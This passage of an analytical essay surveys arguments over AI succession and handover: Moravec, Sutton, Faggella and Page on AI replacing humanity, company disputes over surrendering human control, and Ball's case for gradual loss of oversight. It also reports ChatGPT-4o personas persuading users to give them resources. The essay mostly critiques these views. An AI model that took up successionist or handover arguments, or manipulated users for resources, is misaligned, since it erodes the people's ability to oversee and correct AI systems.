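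Funding doesn't make an argument wrong, but The New Republic also has a better objection, which is that abundance writers often want to weaken the hearings, lawsuits and air-quality rules that residents use to fight data centres. In Memphis, Musk's company xAI began operating a data centre without going through the permit process. The site added pollution to an already polluted area, and even some city council members didn't know what was happening because more than a dozen local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements.

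Someone who judges rules case by case can answer part of this. Residents who block new flats are often protecting a view at the expense of people who need homes. It is reasonable to give more weight to residents who object to a data centre's exhaust fumes, because they are protecting their health and most of the data centre's benefits go to people elsewhere. In Memphis, a strict, promptly enforced limit on emissions might have protected residents better than a long series of hearings, and an honest builder could have planned around it more easily. But the movement then has to say which vetoes it would keep. The Institute for Progress suggested federal land for its zones partly because local control is limited there, which would save time but is also what opponents of data centres fear.

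State AI laws divide the movement too. Scott Wiener, a California state senator whom housing campaigners admire for making it easier to build flats, also wrote SB-1047, an AI safety bill that was vetoed. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan and was a featured speaker at Abundance 2025, opposed the bill and wants a federal law to override many state AI rules.

### Cowen on life after strong AI

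Members also disagree about what they are preparing for. The Institute for Progress asks what defences people would need if superintelligence were widely available and almost free. Cowen (2026) doubts that there will be a clear threshold to prepare for. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in London on 8 July 2026, he said he expected very strong AI but saw a continuum, and wasn't convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a well-defined concept.

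Cowen expects people to spend a long time rebuilding nearly every institution, and he isn't sure they will do it well. He cites Buffalo, New York, where he finds the buildings from before 1940 gorgeous and the later ones horrible. Americans needed about 40 years to make the best use of electricity. He thinks AI will take less time, but much longer than the year or two that some people he knows at Anthropic expect.

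He doesn't predict mass unemployment, partly because of comparative advantage, though that argument doesn't settle how much the remaining work would pay. He expects many people to collect data that AI systems lack, or to run or take part in experiments. Others would lose status. He suggested that over 20 or 25 years perhaps two thirds of the well-educated professionals who succeed by following the rules could be "toast". He also expects governments and AI companies to compete while depending on each other, without settling who has legitimate authority. He thinks strong AI will probably be good on balance, but added that people should be agnostic about a change this large, and that anyone who is agnostic while life is going well ought to worry.

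Cowen's point that institutions change slowly is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic growth, since a hospital or a court has to change its habits before AI can transform it. It is less reassuring about misalignment, because a system trying to escape human control wouldn't have to wait for institutions to adopt it.

### When there may be no second attempt

Trial and error is central to this way of thinking. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the same complaint about the precautionary principle that Andreessen later made, and added that people who avoid new risks leave existing dangers in place. When a reader quoted Wildavsky in the comments on a draft of Crawford's essay *Towards a philosophy of safety*, Crawford largely agreed but made an exception for existential risk, where "there is literally no way to learn or recover from mistakes."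 The worse the risk, he wrote, the more analysis people need to do in advance.

That is an important concession, and Crawford knows that foresight has limits. At first, nobody suspected that X-rays, which people can't see or feel, might be harmful. He adds that general progress protects people even from dangers they haven't foreseen, because a society with more wealth, better science and broad antiviral drugs can cope with more kinds of shock. This is true of a new virus or a storm, but a superintelligence might get round such protection, as it might get round Buterin's defences, and general progress might also make it more capable.

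The Institute for Progress proposes an "adaptation buffer". AI companies usually see a dangerous ability in their own newest models before it becomes widely available, and governments could use the interval to prepare. If an unreleased model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, officials could stockpile protective equipment and start testing sewage for new germs. If a year passed before others had the same ability, a six-month stockpiling programme would finish in time, but a vaccine factory that took three years would not. The buffer works well against terrorists and criminals who have to wait for the technology. It doesn't help if the unreleased model is the danger, because the emergency could begin inside the laboratory before the interval started.

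Crawford also declines to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because he thinks there are too many unknowns. Collier replied that the main arguments for concern rest on existing systems and what they might do within a few years or decades, so people can judge them like other forecasts. Even without giving a number, anyone who rejects a licensing law is assuming something about how much it would lower the chance of human extinction. A reduction of one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average among the 8 billion people now alive, and a reduction of one in a thousand would save about 8 million.

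Crawford accepts some bans, provided they are narrow or temporary. He would forbid experiments that make pathogens more dangerous and have little scientific benefit, and he approves of how biologists paused some genetic engineering in the 1970s until they agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference. The same reasoning could justify a pause on the most capable AI systems until researchers reached a stated safety goal.

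A pause also needs enforcement, and the history of nuclear weapons suggests how difficult that is. John F. Kennedy warned in 1960 that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, but only France and China joined the nuclear powers in those years. The Institute for Progress credits decades of deliberate effort for the slow spread since then. Inspectors could help because they can track the uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires. The closest equivalent for AI is a large stock of advanced chips, and Crawford opposes both licensing them and tracking them worldwide. The Institute is more willing to monitor hardware, and has proposed letting companies export more chips to suspected smuggling hubs if the chips can report their location. But it designed that scheme to keep chips out of China, and a pause would have to bind American laboratories too.

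## Why do some people accept the replacement of humanity by AI?

Crawford regards human extinction as the one mistake nobody could learn from. Successionists think the replacement of humanity by AI would be acceptable or even good, usually because they see AIs as humanity's descendants or expect them to have better lives than people do. Many also say nobody can stop it.

### Predicting, accepting and welcoming replacement

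Successionists often conflate three claims: that AI will replace humanity, that this would be acceptable, and that it would be good. People's attitudes toward their own deaths show how these claims differ. Almost everyone expects to die, many people come to accept it, and few think their death will make the world better.

Some people who build AI expect it to take over but do not welcome the prospect. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes a man at one of the big laboratories who expects an AI, with luck a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome" but saw no alternative, and his greatest fear was that everyone might die. Other AI researchers have gone further. Charles Rubin, an early critic, was struck in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* that some went beyond predicting the end of humanity to "wholehearted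 advocacy".

"Replacement" is ambiguous too. Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label hides a larger group, who reject AI successors but still want posthumans to replace the human species. They hope to become those posthumans by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres is right that ordinary humans could disappear either way. Choosing to change is different from being replaced by AI, but that difference is little help to people who can't afford the change or don't want it.

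### Children, gods and worthy successors

The idea that AI systems are humanity's offspring comes largely from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who published *Mind Children* in 1988. He expected machines to overtake people and wasn't alarmed, because he considered them "ourselves in more potent form". He thought humanity should act like good parents, who give their children every advantage and step aside when they have nothing more to contribute. But children don't normally cause their parents' deaths by growing up. They also inherit more than ideas, including a need for company and a fear of pain, and a machine may inherit neither.

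Hugo de Garis, who spent years trying to build artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that people would divide over whether to build "artilects", machines of godlike intelligence. Those he called Cosmists would want to build them even at the risk of human extinction, while the Terrans would fight to prevent it. He expected the war to kill billions. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists himself, though the prospect of war troubled him.

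The best-known quarrel on the subject took place at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled that Larry Page, co-founder of Google, described digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. When Musk disagreed, Page accused him of speciesism, an unfair preference for one's own species. These accounts come from people other than Page, and they don't establish whether he would accept human extinction or only wanted digital minds to be free.

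Musk may have since moved closer to Page. On 5 October 2026, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and isn't needed afterwards. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, understood Musk to be welcoming human replacement. The post is consistent with that reading, but superintelligence could also spread to the stars while people carried on living on Earth.

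Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objects to the demand that AI keep present human values. He argues that every generation has differed from its ancestors, that nobody thinks people in 1700 had a right to dictate today's values, and that preventing all such change would require the power to control everyone's descendants. This is a good reply to people who want the future to stay the same, but it doesn't show that any successor is acceptable, because values since 1700 have changed among people who all needed food, friends and sleep and were brought up by their parents.

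Two philosophers have argued that replacement would be a moral improvement. Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone*, blames evolved human psychology for abuse, discrimination and rape, and doubts that education will cure them. He proposes that people build machines that keep what is good in humanity without its vices, and then die out. His pessimism about education seems too strong, because the murder rate in England has fallen by more than 90% since the Middle Ages, and evolution rarely works that fast. Derek Shiller, in *Bioethics* in 2017, relied less on human wickedness. He argued that people have a strong reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice, and that artificial creatures with better lives than ours might make the world better.

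Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, would accept humanity's replacement only by a "worthy successor", and he thinks creating one should be the purpose of advanced AI. This successor would be more capable, more intelligent and better able to survive than all of humanity, and therefore more morally valuable. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers, an expanding range he calls "potentia", as well as new kinds of experience. But greater capability and ability to survive don't by themselves bring greater moral value. A tyrant is more capable than a newborn baby, and bacteria survive better than either, but this doesn't make them more morally valuable.

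Faggella has also called for international coordination, so that a commercial race doesn't produce an unworthy successor. A successionist therefore needn't be an accelerationist, because someone who cares which machine replaces humanity has a reason not to rush building it.

In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that might not be the best one to carry it. Over drinks, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.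 That would probably be little comfort to people facing death. A biologist preferred to merge people with machines, and expected only a select group to make it through.

Samuel concludes that successionism isn't a fringe view, but the guest list is weak evidence for that, because guests don't necessarily agree with their host. One guest, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the others that he wanted AI to be just a tool.

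### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. He gave the case for inevitability its clearest form in conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025):

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
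2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will inevitably pass to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented.

Sutton's first premise, that people have no shared view of how to run the world, is meant to explain why nobody will prevent the second and third from coming true. It describes the present, but the argument needs it to hold until somebody builds superintelligence. The argument also needs governments to be unable to agree even on a single prohibition, which takes much less than a shared view of how to run the world. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol without one. AI is worth far more money than the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, so Sutton may be right that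 an agreement would fail, but that makes succession likely, not inevitable.

The fourth premise fits the history of humans and other animals, but it fits human society less well, since the cleverest people rarely govern. Sutton, following the computer scientist John McCarthy, defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. That ability also depends on land, money and soldiers. The definition also doesn't specify the goals, and a superintelligent system whose only goal was to serve its owners would add to their power. Sutton therefore also has to assume that at least some systems will seek power for themselves and that nobody will be able to stop them. He could argue that among many competing systems, those that seek resources will end up with most of them. That is plausible, but it depends on how people build the systems.

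Even if all the premises are true, they don't establish that humans will disappear. The conclusion allows for augmented humans being in charge, and humans could lose power without dying out. Chimpanzees lost control of their future to humans long ago and still exist, although precariously.

None of the four premises is about what is good or bad, so, like Verdon's physics, they can't justify approving of AI replacing humanity. Sutton doesn't claim that they do, and says the possibilities include both good and bad outcomes. Patel accepted the premises and the conclusion but was still worried.

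Sutton gives separate reasons for approving of the replacement. He thinks people should be proud, because humanity has tried for thousands of years to understand intelligence. He says that from "the point of view of the universe", AI begins one of four great stages. In his account, dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, and planets to life. Living things, which reproduce without understanding how they work, are now creating designed minds. He also says that humans shouldn't feel entitled to a good future just because they were here first, and that their record is far from perfect.

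Pride in a discovery doesn't commit anyone to giving it power. Many of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb wanted it strictly controlled. A later stage of the universe isn't always a better one either, since astronomers expect the Sun to eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. The account of design assumes that people will understand the minds they build, but engineers already train AI models whose inner workings they largely don't understand.

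Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. If so, calling them offspring doesn't give people a reason to choose one view over the other. Patel replied that kinship wouldn't be enough to justify handing over the future, because Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand it to them. In response to the argument from humanity's poor record, he pointed out that a Russian who was tired of the tsar still had reason to ask what would come next before supporting a revolution. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and added that any change should be voluntary.

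The thinkers divide roughly as follows.

| | Will it happen? | Would it be acceptable? | Would it be good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the machines are our children |
| De Garis | Probably, after a war | Yes | Yes, though he dreads the war |
| Page, as others recall him | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hanson | AI descendants will probably dominate | Yes | He makes no general claim |
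| Dietrich | Only if people choose it | Yes | Yes, because machines could lack our vices |
| Faggella | Something will succeed humanity | Only if the successor is worthy | Only if the successor is worthy |
| Sutton | Yes, or augmented humans will take over | Yes, if it is voluntary | It could be |
| Teslo's laboratory employee | AI will rule | Reluctantly | No |

### Valuable to whom?

Samuel's main objection is that value is always value to someone. When successionists say a more valuable species should replace humanity, she asks who it would be more valuable to, and answers that "we're valuable to us." This is a strong objection to Sutton's appeal to the great stages of the universe, because those stages don't matter to the universe. It is weaker against Faggella and Shiller, because a conscious successor would also be someone, and its life would matter to it.

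One argument for accepting replacement is that more good lives are better than fewer, whoever lives them. Suppose 10 billion humans have lives worth 5 units each and 100 billion machines could have lives worth 8. The totals are 50 billion and 800 billion, so anyone who cares only about the total should prefer the machines. Many philosophers reject that way of counting because nobody suffers by never coming into existence. If nobody builds the machines, no one has a complaint, whereas people who die to make room for them have a very serious one.

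But even someone who cares only about the total amount of happiness has little reason to want people gone. The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars, and machines that could settle them would lose almost nothing by leaving one to humans. Increasing total happiness is a reason to create happy machines, if such machines are possible, but a successionist who also supports replacing humans has to explain why the two couldn't coexist.

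### Is loyalty to humanity a prejudice?

Page's charge of speciesism gets its force from the campaigns against racism. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous by arguing that an animal's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a human. Singer's principle is that people should give equal weight to equal interests. This doesn't require humans to die out in favour of a happier species, and people who campaign for animals don't want them to replace humans.

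Bernard Williams defended favoring humans in "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death. He argued that racists usually justify themselves with false claims about the other race because "he's white" is hardly a reason on its own, whereas "it's a human being" is a reason, for example for a rescuer to stop and help. Williams then imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who decide that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. He thought people who sided with the aliens because their reasoning was impartial would have missed the obvious question of whose side they themselves were on.

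Successionists can reply that people have asked the same question in defence of tribes and empires, which is a fair warning that loyalty can go too far. Parents may feed their own children first, but they may not poison the neighbours' children. By the same standard, Page's accusation would fit someone who tormented conscious machines for fun, but not someone who declined to let them replace humanity.

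Nina Panickssery takes a similar position in *why i am not a successionist*. She would rather have humanity's actual descendants spread over the planets than have a better AI replace them, even if they spread more slowly and had less total well-being. She also agrees that if extinction were almost certain anyway, it would be worth trying to leave a worthy successor behind. She objects to people who would choose the successor when humanity could survive.

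### Would the successors feel anything?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander considers the possibility that machines might take over the universe without being conscious. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AI has nothing like them. He would also be more willing to accept successors that were clearly distinct individuals. He worries that a love of art or music might not survive the change, since physics would be useful to a machine with almost any goal but songs might not be.

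Faggella accepts the point about consciousness, since he requires successors to be conscious, but nobody has a reliable test for it. To use invented figures, suppose a successor civilisation would be worth ten times a human one if its members were conscious and nothing if they weren't, and there is a 30% chance that they would be. Replacing humanity now would have an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3, compared with 1 for keeping it. If a century of research could settle the question, people could wait and step aside only if the answer was yes. That would be worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7, and a century is a short delay for a civilisation that might last a million years. Waiting would be better unless the chance of losing everything in the meantime was above about 19%. A century might not be long enough, but even someone with successionist values would have a strong reason not to hurry if research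 could make the answer clearer.

### Who would agree to it?

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way mainly by force or trickery. De Garis's war would be an example of force. Even if 99% of the world's 8 billion people volunteered to make way for machines, 80 million would still refuse. Replacing them too wouldn't be voluntary, so Sutton's wish for voluntary change seems to rule out complete replacement unless everyone agrees.

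Sutton says that most people have never had much influence over atomic bombs or governments. Faggella's podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, the second in his series on worthy successors, is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". But people with little say over their future have reason to want more, rather than give up what little they have. Sutton also finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, but building a successor for everyone else is at least as aggressive.

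Gradual replacement is harder to object to. People might come to prefer AI companions to having children, and over several centuries humanity could dwindle without anyone dying early. Each person would have chosen freely, at least nominally. Kulveit worries that AIs could persuade people to accept this, and consent means less when the party that benefits is much better at arguing than the person giving it. He notes that some personas of ChatGPT-4o, a model far weaker than a superintelligence, had already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights.

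In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026) says he used to believe that humans are a stepping stone to machine life. He still sees no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines, but he now rejects the view, which he attributes to Faggella, that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and step aside.

### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit mainly asks why people find successionism attractive, whether or not it is true. Most people who build AI know the argument that minds much more powerful than ours would be hard to control, but they also want to think of themselves as good, and this conflict creates cognitive dissonance. Kulveit also points to grief at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side, and the habit of assuming that progress is good.

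People then recombine existing ideas and repeat the combinations that relieve the strain. Successionism relieves it very well because it makes the builder a hero on the right side of history and promises a good future. It combines disgust at human cruelty, ideas from the fight against racism, and Moravec's comparison of AIs to children. Kulveit thinks chatbots may spread the idea too, because without moderation, personas that claim to be conscious and form bonds with users tend to multiply. Companies counter this by training their assistants to appear harmless and often to deny being conscious.

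He suggests that people should think again when an elegant answer to the worry about AI also makes them heroes. This is good advice, but explaining why successionism appeals to people doesn't show that it is wrong. He thinks it is false and dangerous, and gives his reasons in an appendix. Others could explain his own side's beliefs in a similar way. Cowen has suggested that belief in AI catastrophe is appealing partly because people feel they know a hugely important secret, but that doesn't make the danger unreal.

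Kulveit also says the same strain can lead people to decide that the risk is low, or that it is better if responsible people build AI first. He considers successionism a less common result. So the strain might explain why AI researchers want a comforting belief, but it can't by itself explain why one becomes a successionist and another decides there is nothing to fear.

If his account is right, the pressure should grow as advanced AI gets closer and be strongest among people close to the work. Moravec, de Garis and Sutton all worked in AI or robotics, which fits. But Moravec published *Mind Children* decades before most researchers thought such machines were near, and Dietrich and Shiller are philosophers who reached the conclusion by argument. A proper test would compare AI developers with outsiders who hold the same views about consciousness and ethics. If the developers were no more likely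 to be successionists, the strain of building AI would explain very little.

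## Which accelerationists think human survival matters?

Andreessen and Buterin both want people to survive and stay in charge, as do most supporters of progress studies. The founders of effective accelerationism would accept a civilisation of machines as long as it kept growing, and successionists would accept or even prefer one. People could survive but lose all control, and machines that replaced them might or might not feel anything. Five outcomes cover most of what the camps discuss.

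1. **Humans keep control.** AI may be cleverer than anyone, but people decide what it is for and can change their minds.
2. **Humans merge with machines**, through brain implants or uploaded minds, and the merged beings run things.
3. **Humans survive after a handover.** They may live well, but AI systems permanently make the decisions that shape the future.
4. **Conscious AI replaces humans.**
5. **Unconscious AI replaces humans.** The machines build and explore, but nobody is left to enjoy it.

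### What the camps have written

In their 2022 notes, Verdon and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they don't mind whether intelligence runs on brains or computers. They contrast this with transhumanism, whose supporters want people to improve themselves, and compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. Verdon thinks consciousness must leave biology behind to reach the stars.

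Their best argument is that if every species in our family tree had feared "evolutionary forks", humans would never have existed. But a fork can leave both branches alive. The human and chimpanzee lines split more than six million years ago, and both still exist. The Neanderthals, a closer branch, died out not long after modern humans spread through Europe, so they would have had good reason to object, however well things turned out for us.

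Verdon and bayeslord are indifferent to human survival rather than hostile to it, and they don't call for anyone's death. But people who have no allegiance to human life have no reason to protect it if that requires large sacrifices, for example if data centres need the land that grows people's food.

Verdon has since softened his tone but not his position. The aims he described to Hsu in July 2026 were to hold together for as long as possible and to avoid unnecessary suffering, and a civilisation made up only of machines could still meet them.

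Andreessen, by contrast, does seem to think human survival matters, since he hopes in his manifesto for a population of 50 billion or more. He confidently predicts that people will stay in charge, but he offers no plan in case he is wrong.

Buterin's long-term plan is for people to merge with AI. In his 2023 essay he described this as the most natural route to a future in which people are "not just pets". He would start with brain-computer interfaces, so that human thought remained part of every important decision. He thus accepts a large change in what people are in order to preserve their control.

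| | Founders of e/acc | Andreessen | Buterin | Successionists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | Too limiting if it means staying as we are | Wants and expects it | Wants it | Doubt that it can last |
| Humans merge with machines | Welcome leaving biology | Not part of his case | Accepts it to keep control | Sutton thinks it possible |
| Humans survive after a handover | Distrust any central controller | Thinks AI won't want power | Rejects it | Sutton accepts it if voluntary |
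| Conscious AI replaces humans | Acceptable | Against his aims | Rejects it | Good, if the successor is worthy |
| Unconscious AI replaces humans | Think it unlikely | Against his aims | Rejects it | Faggella rejects it |

Crawford and the Institute for Progress mostly take for granted that people will remain the ones who decide.

### One future, three standards

Suppose people have fewer and fewer children until the last human dies comfortably in 2400, by which time AI systems have begun to settle other stars. Whether this is a disaster depends on what one values.

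Someone who counts only the interests of people now alive will find little wrong with human extinction if nobody living in 2026 dies early. It would harm only those who wanted descendants or cared whether humanity continued. The same person would completely condemn an extinction in which everyone died painlessly tonight, because 8 billion people would lose perhaps 40 years each, or 320 billion years of life in total.

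Judging the future only by its total conscious welfare leads to a different answer. Suppose the AI civilisation has a thousand times as many minds as humanity would have had. If the machines are conscious and live as well as people, the future is a thousand times better than one with only humans. If they feel nothing, it is worth nothing, and if they are miserable, it is far worse than nothing. Leaving misery aside, someone who counts only the total should prefer replacement even if the chance that the machines are conscious and happy is just 0.2%. Few people would take that bet, which is a reason to doubt that the total is all that matters.

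Judged by the growth of intelligence, the future is a success whether or not the machines feel anything, and even if they killed everyone, provided their intelligence kept growing.

The camps can agree on speed because, for now, it serves all three standards. A faster cure for cancer saves living people, adds to welfare and leaves more scientists at work. The standards diverge only once AI could carry on without people. Verdon's measure is then closest to the growth of intelligence, while Andreessen's argument that delay kills is about people who are alive or soon will be. That argument alone gives him no reason to object to a slow, painless extinction, but his wish for 50 billion people does.

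Buterin's main concern is that people keep choosing their own future, which none of the three standards measures. He would reject a handover that left everyone healthy and happy, even though it would do well on all three.

### What researchers and the public expect

Pollsters have mostly asked how likely an AI catastrophe is, not whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humans. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some of them how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second figure should be no higher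 than the first. The wording clearly affected the answers. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, and a researcher who would welcome a worthy successor to humanity could give the same number as one who would dread being replaced.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. In it, 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until they could prove it safe and controllable, or should never build it. This suggests caution, but most people who want proof of safety first have presumably not considered whether a safe AI should govern them.

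Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested something closer to the example of painless extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), though without AI. They asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to compare a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity with one that killed everyone. Most thought people should prevent extinction, but most didn't consider the loss of the last 20% uniquely bad. More people considered it uniquely bad when the catastrophe sterilized its victims instead of killing them. The researchers concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths rather than the lost future. So a painless extinction may not trouble people less, because they would have only the lost future to think about.

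### The quarrel over handover

In November 2026, AI companies quarreled publicly over who should run the future. On 11 November, Teslo described "handoverism", the view that humanity should survive but let AI decide its direction. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found that many people there considered a benevolent AI ruler one of the better outcomes.

Teslo's main example was Scott Alexander, who imagined a godlike AI that people were satisfied was fully aligned, and asked why they shouldn't simply tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". In *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, Parekh (2026) describes this as the furthest of five versions of handoverism, and says he would prefer billions of AIs working for 8 billion people. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and asks when most of humanity would have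 consented. The question of consent would remain even if researchers found a way to establish benevolence.

Alexander does not follow Verdon, but he sees a case for some companies to hurry. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises the plan Alexander wants to keep available, in which the careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then use their lead to make it safe. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as a nationalistic race, since in both cases people accelerate because they believe they are the good guys. He says he has only medium confidence in this argument. The plan also leaves open who would control the system once it was safe.

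*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and an old company slide with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman had recently spoken against giving up human control. Both are competitors of Anthropic, which was going public that month.

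The slide is weak evidence of a plan, because the phrase appears in brackets inside a question about what Anthropic's vision should be in 5, 10 or 15 years. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, dates the slide to 2023. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* attributes it to Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and quotes more of it.

Dario Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* carries his full post. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always claimed it makes better and faster decisions than democracy, but that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument applies to government by AI. He distinguished governing the world from particular tasks,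 such as driving a car or designing a drug, and said he had mixed views on automating tasks. For example, he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

That distinction deals with most of the remarks Mills quoted, including one about turning "life-critical" cases over to AI. It works less well for a passage in Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" suggesting that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in humans, because distributing resources is a large part of governing. Amodei presented this as only one possible economy, and said the AI's judgement could derive from human values.

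Obsolete, which opposes building AI to replace human labour, objects instead that companies ask the public only how to adjust such AI. Its writer argues that a truly democratic process would begin by asking whether to build it at all. He accepts that it might become unethical to let a human surgeon operate if robots were much better. But he argues that individuals handing over particular decisions is very different from a few technologists permanently handing over everyone's.

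### Losing control without deciding to

Dean Ball, now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks a handover could happen without anyone choosing it. He made the case in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. The written version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, gives his own views, not the company's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than humans can, even with AI's help. If people only slow the business down, its owners have a strong reason to stop interfering. When every company does the same, the market may come to serve machines more than people.

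If a manager takes an hour to check each decision that an AI makes in a minute, checking makes the process about 60 times slower. If a better AI makes each decision in a second, checking makes it about 3,600 times slower. Keeping a person involved therefore causes a greater relative delay as AI gets faster, and a company that accepts the delay loses business to one that doesn't.

Amodei's distinction doesn't remove this danger, because many sensible decisions to automate tasks could add up to a loss of control that nobody chose. Ownership offers some protection. Shareholders leave most decisions to managers and can still dismiss them, so delegation needn't be permanent. But owners would have to understand what the machines were doing well enough to know when to step in.

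In September, Dean Ball wrote in *These Parchment Barriers* that no amount of growth would be worth the loss of individual autonomy in the long run. He calls his position "human chauvinism", the view that people are entitled to go on running civilisation because they built it. Like Buterin, he feared that AI could free rulers from depending on soldiers, and he added that they might no longer depend on taxpayers either. His remedies may aggravate that problem. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of the lecture, they include restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry.

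OpenAI itself proposed limits on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for a cap on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The cap could rise as safety methods improve and "as human capabilities grow". The second condition leaves room for something like Buterin's merging. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Altman added that he loved technological acceleration, "but I love people more", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

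OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A score of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, and lower scores are better. Perplexity doesn't measure how fast a system works, how many copies are running or what its owners allow it to do. Ball's managers could lose out to machines no smarter than themselves if those machines were fast and cheap enough, so a cap on intelligence alone wouldn't keep people in charge.

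Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, called OpenAI's statement excellent, but he wrote on 3 December that "‘Handover is not the plan’ is not a plan." He thinks strong forces will push towards a handover once superintelligence exists, and that every known alternative looks even worse. He concludes that if people can't find a good plan even for a superintelligence that shares their aims, they should stop trying to build superintelligence.

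## Can someone expect superintelligence and dismiss its risks?

Someone can expect superintelligence and dismiss its risks without contradicting themselves, but they need a reason to think that a system much cleverer than people would stay under human control. The best-known reason accelerationists have offered is that AI has no wants of its own, but events in 2026 showed that a lack of wants offers little protection.

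### Two descriptions of the same machine

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June essay published before his manifesto, Andreessen (2023) writes that AI will let people take on challenges "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel", and he expects it to become "the control layer for everything in the world". Yet he dismisses the fear that it might kill people as a "superstitious handwave", because a machine "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will."

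His manifesto that October repeated these high hopes. Meyer quotes its forecast of "an intelligence takeoff", and Jones (2023) quotes its description of AI as a "philosopher's stone" that can cure illnesses and stop pandemics.

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the June essay, called this a bait and switch, because Andreessen describes AI as infinitely patient and compassionate when discussing its benefits but as only code when discussing its dangers. Jacobs is right that the description changes, but the two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other. A machine can exceed human abilities without having goals, as a crane does, and the manifesto presents the takeoff as expanding "our capabilities".

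Curing cancer, unlike lifting a beam, would take thousands of decisions about what to test next and what to do when a test fails. A person who made them all would be doing most of the research. The more of those decisions people leave to the system, the less it resembles a crane.

### What the camps expect AI to do

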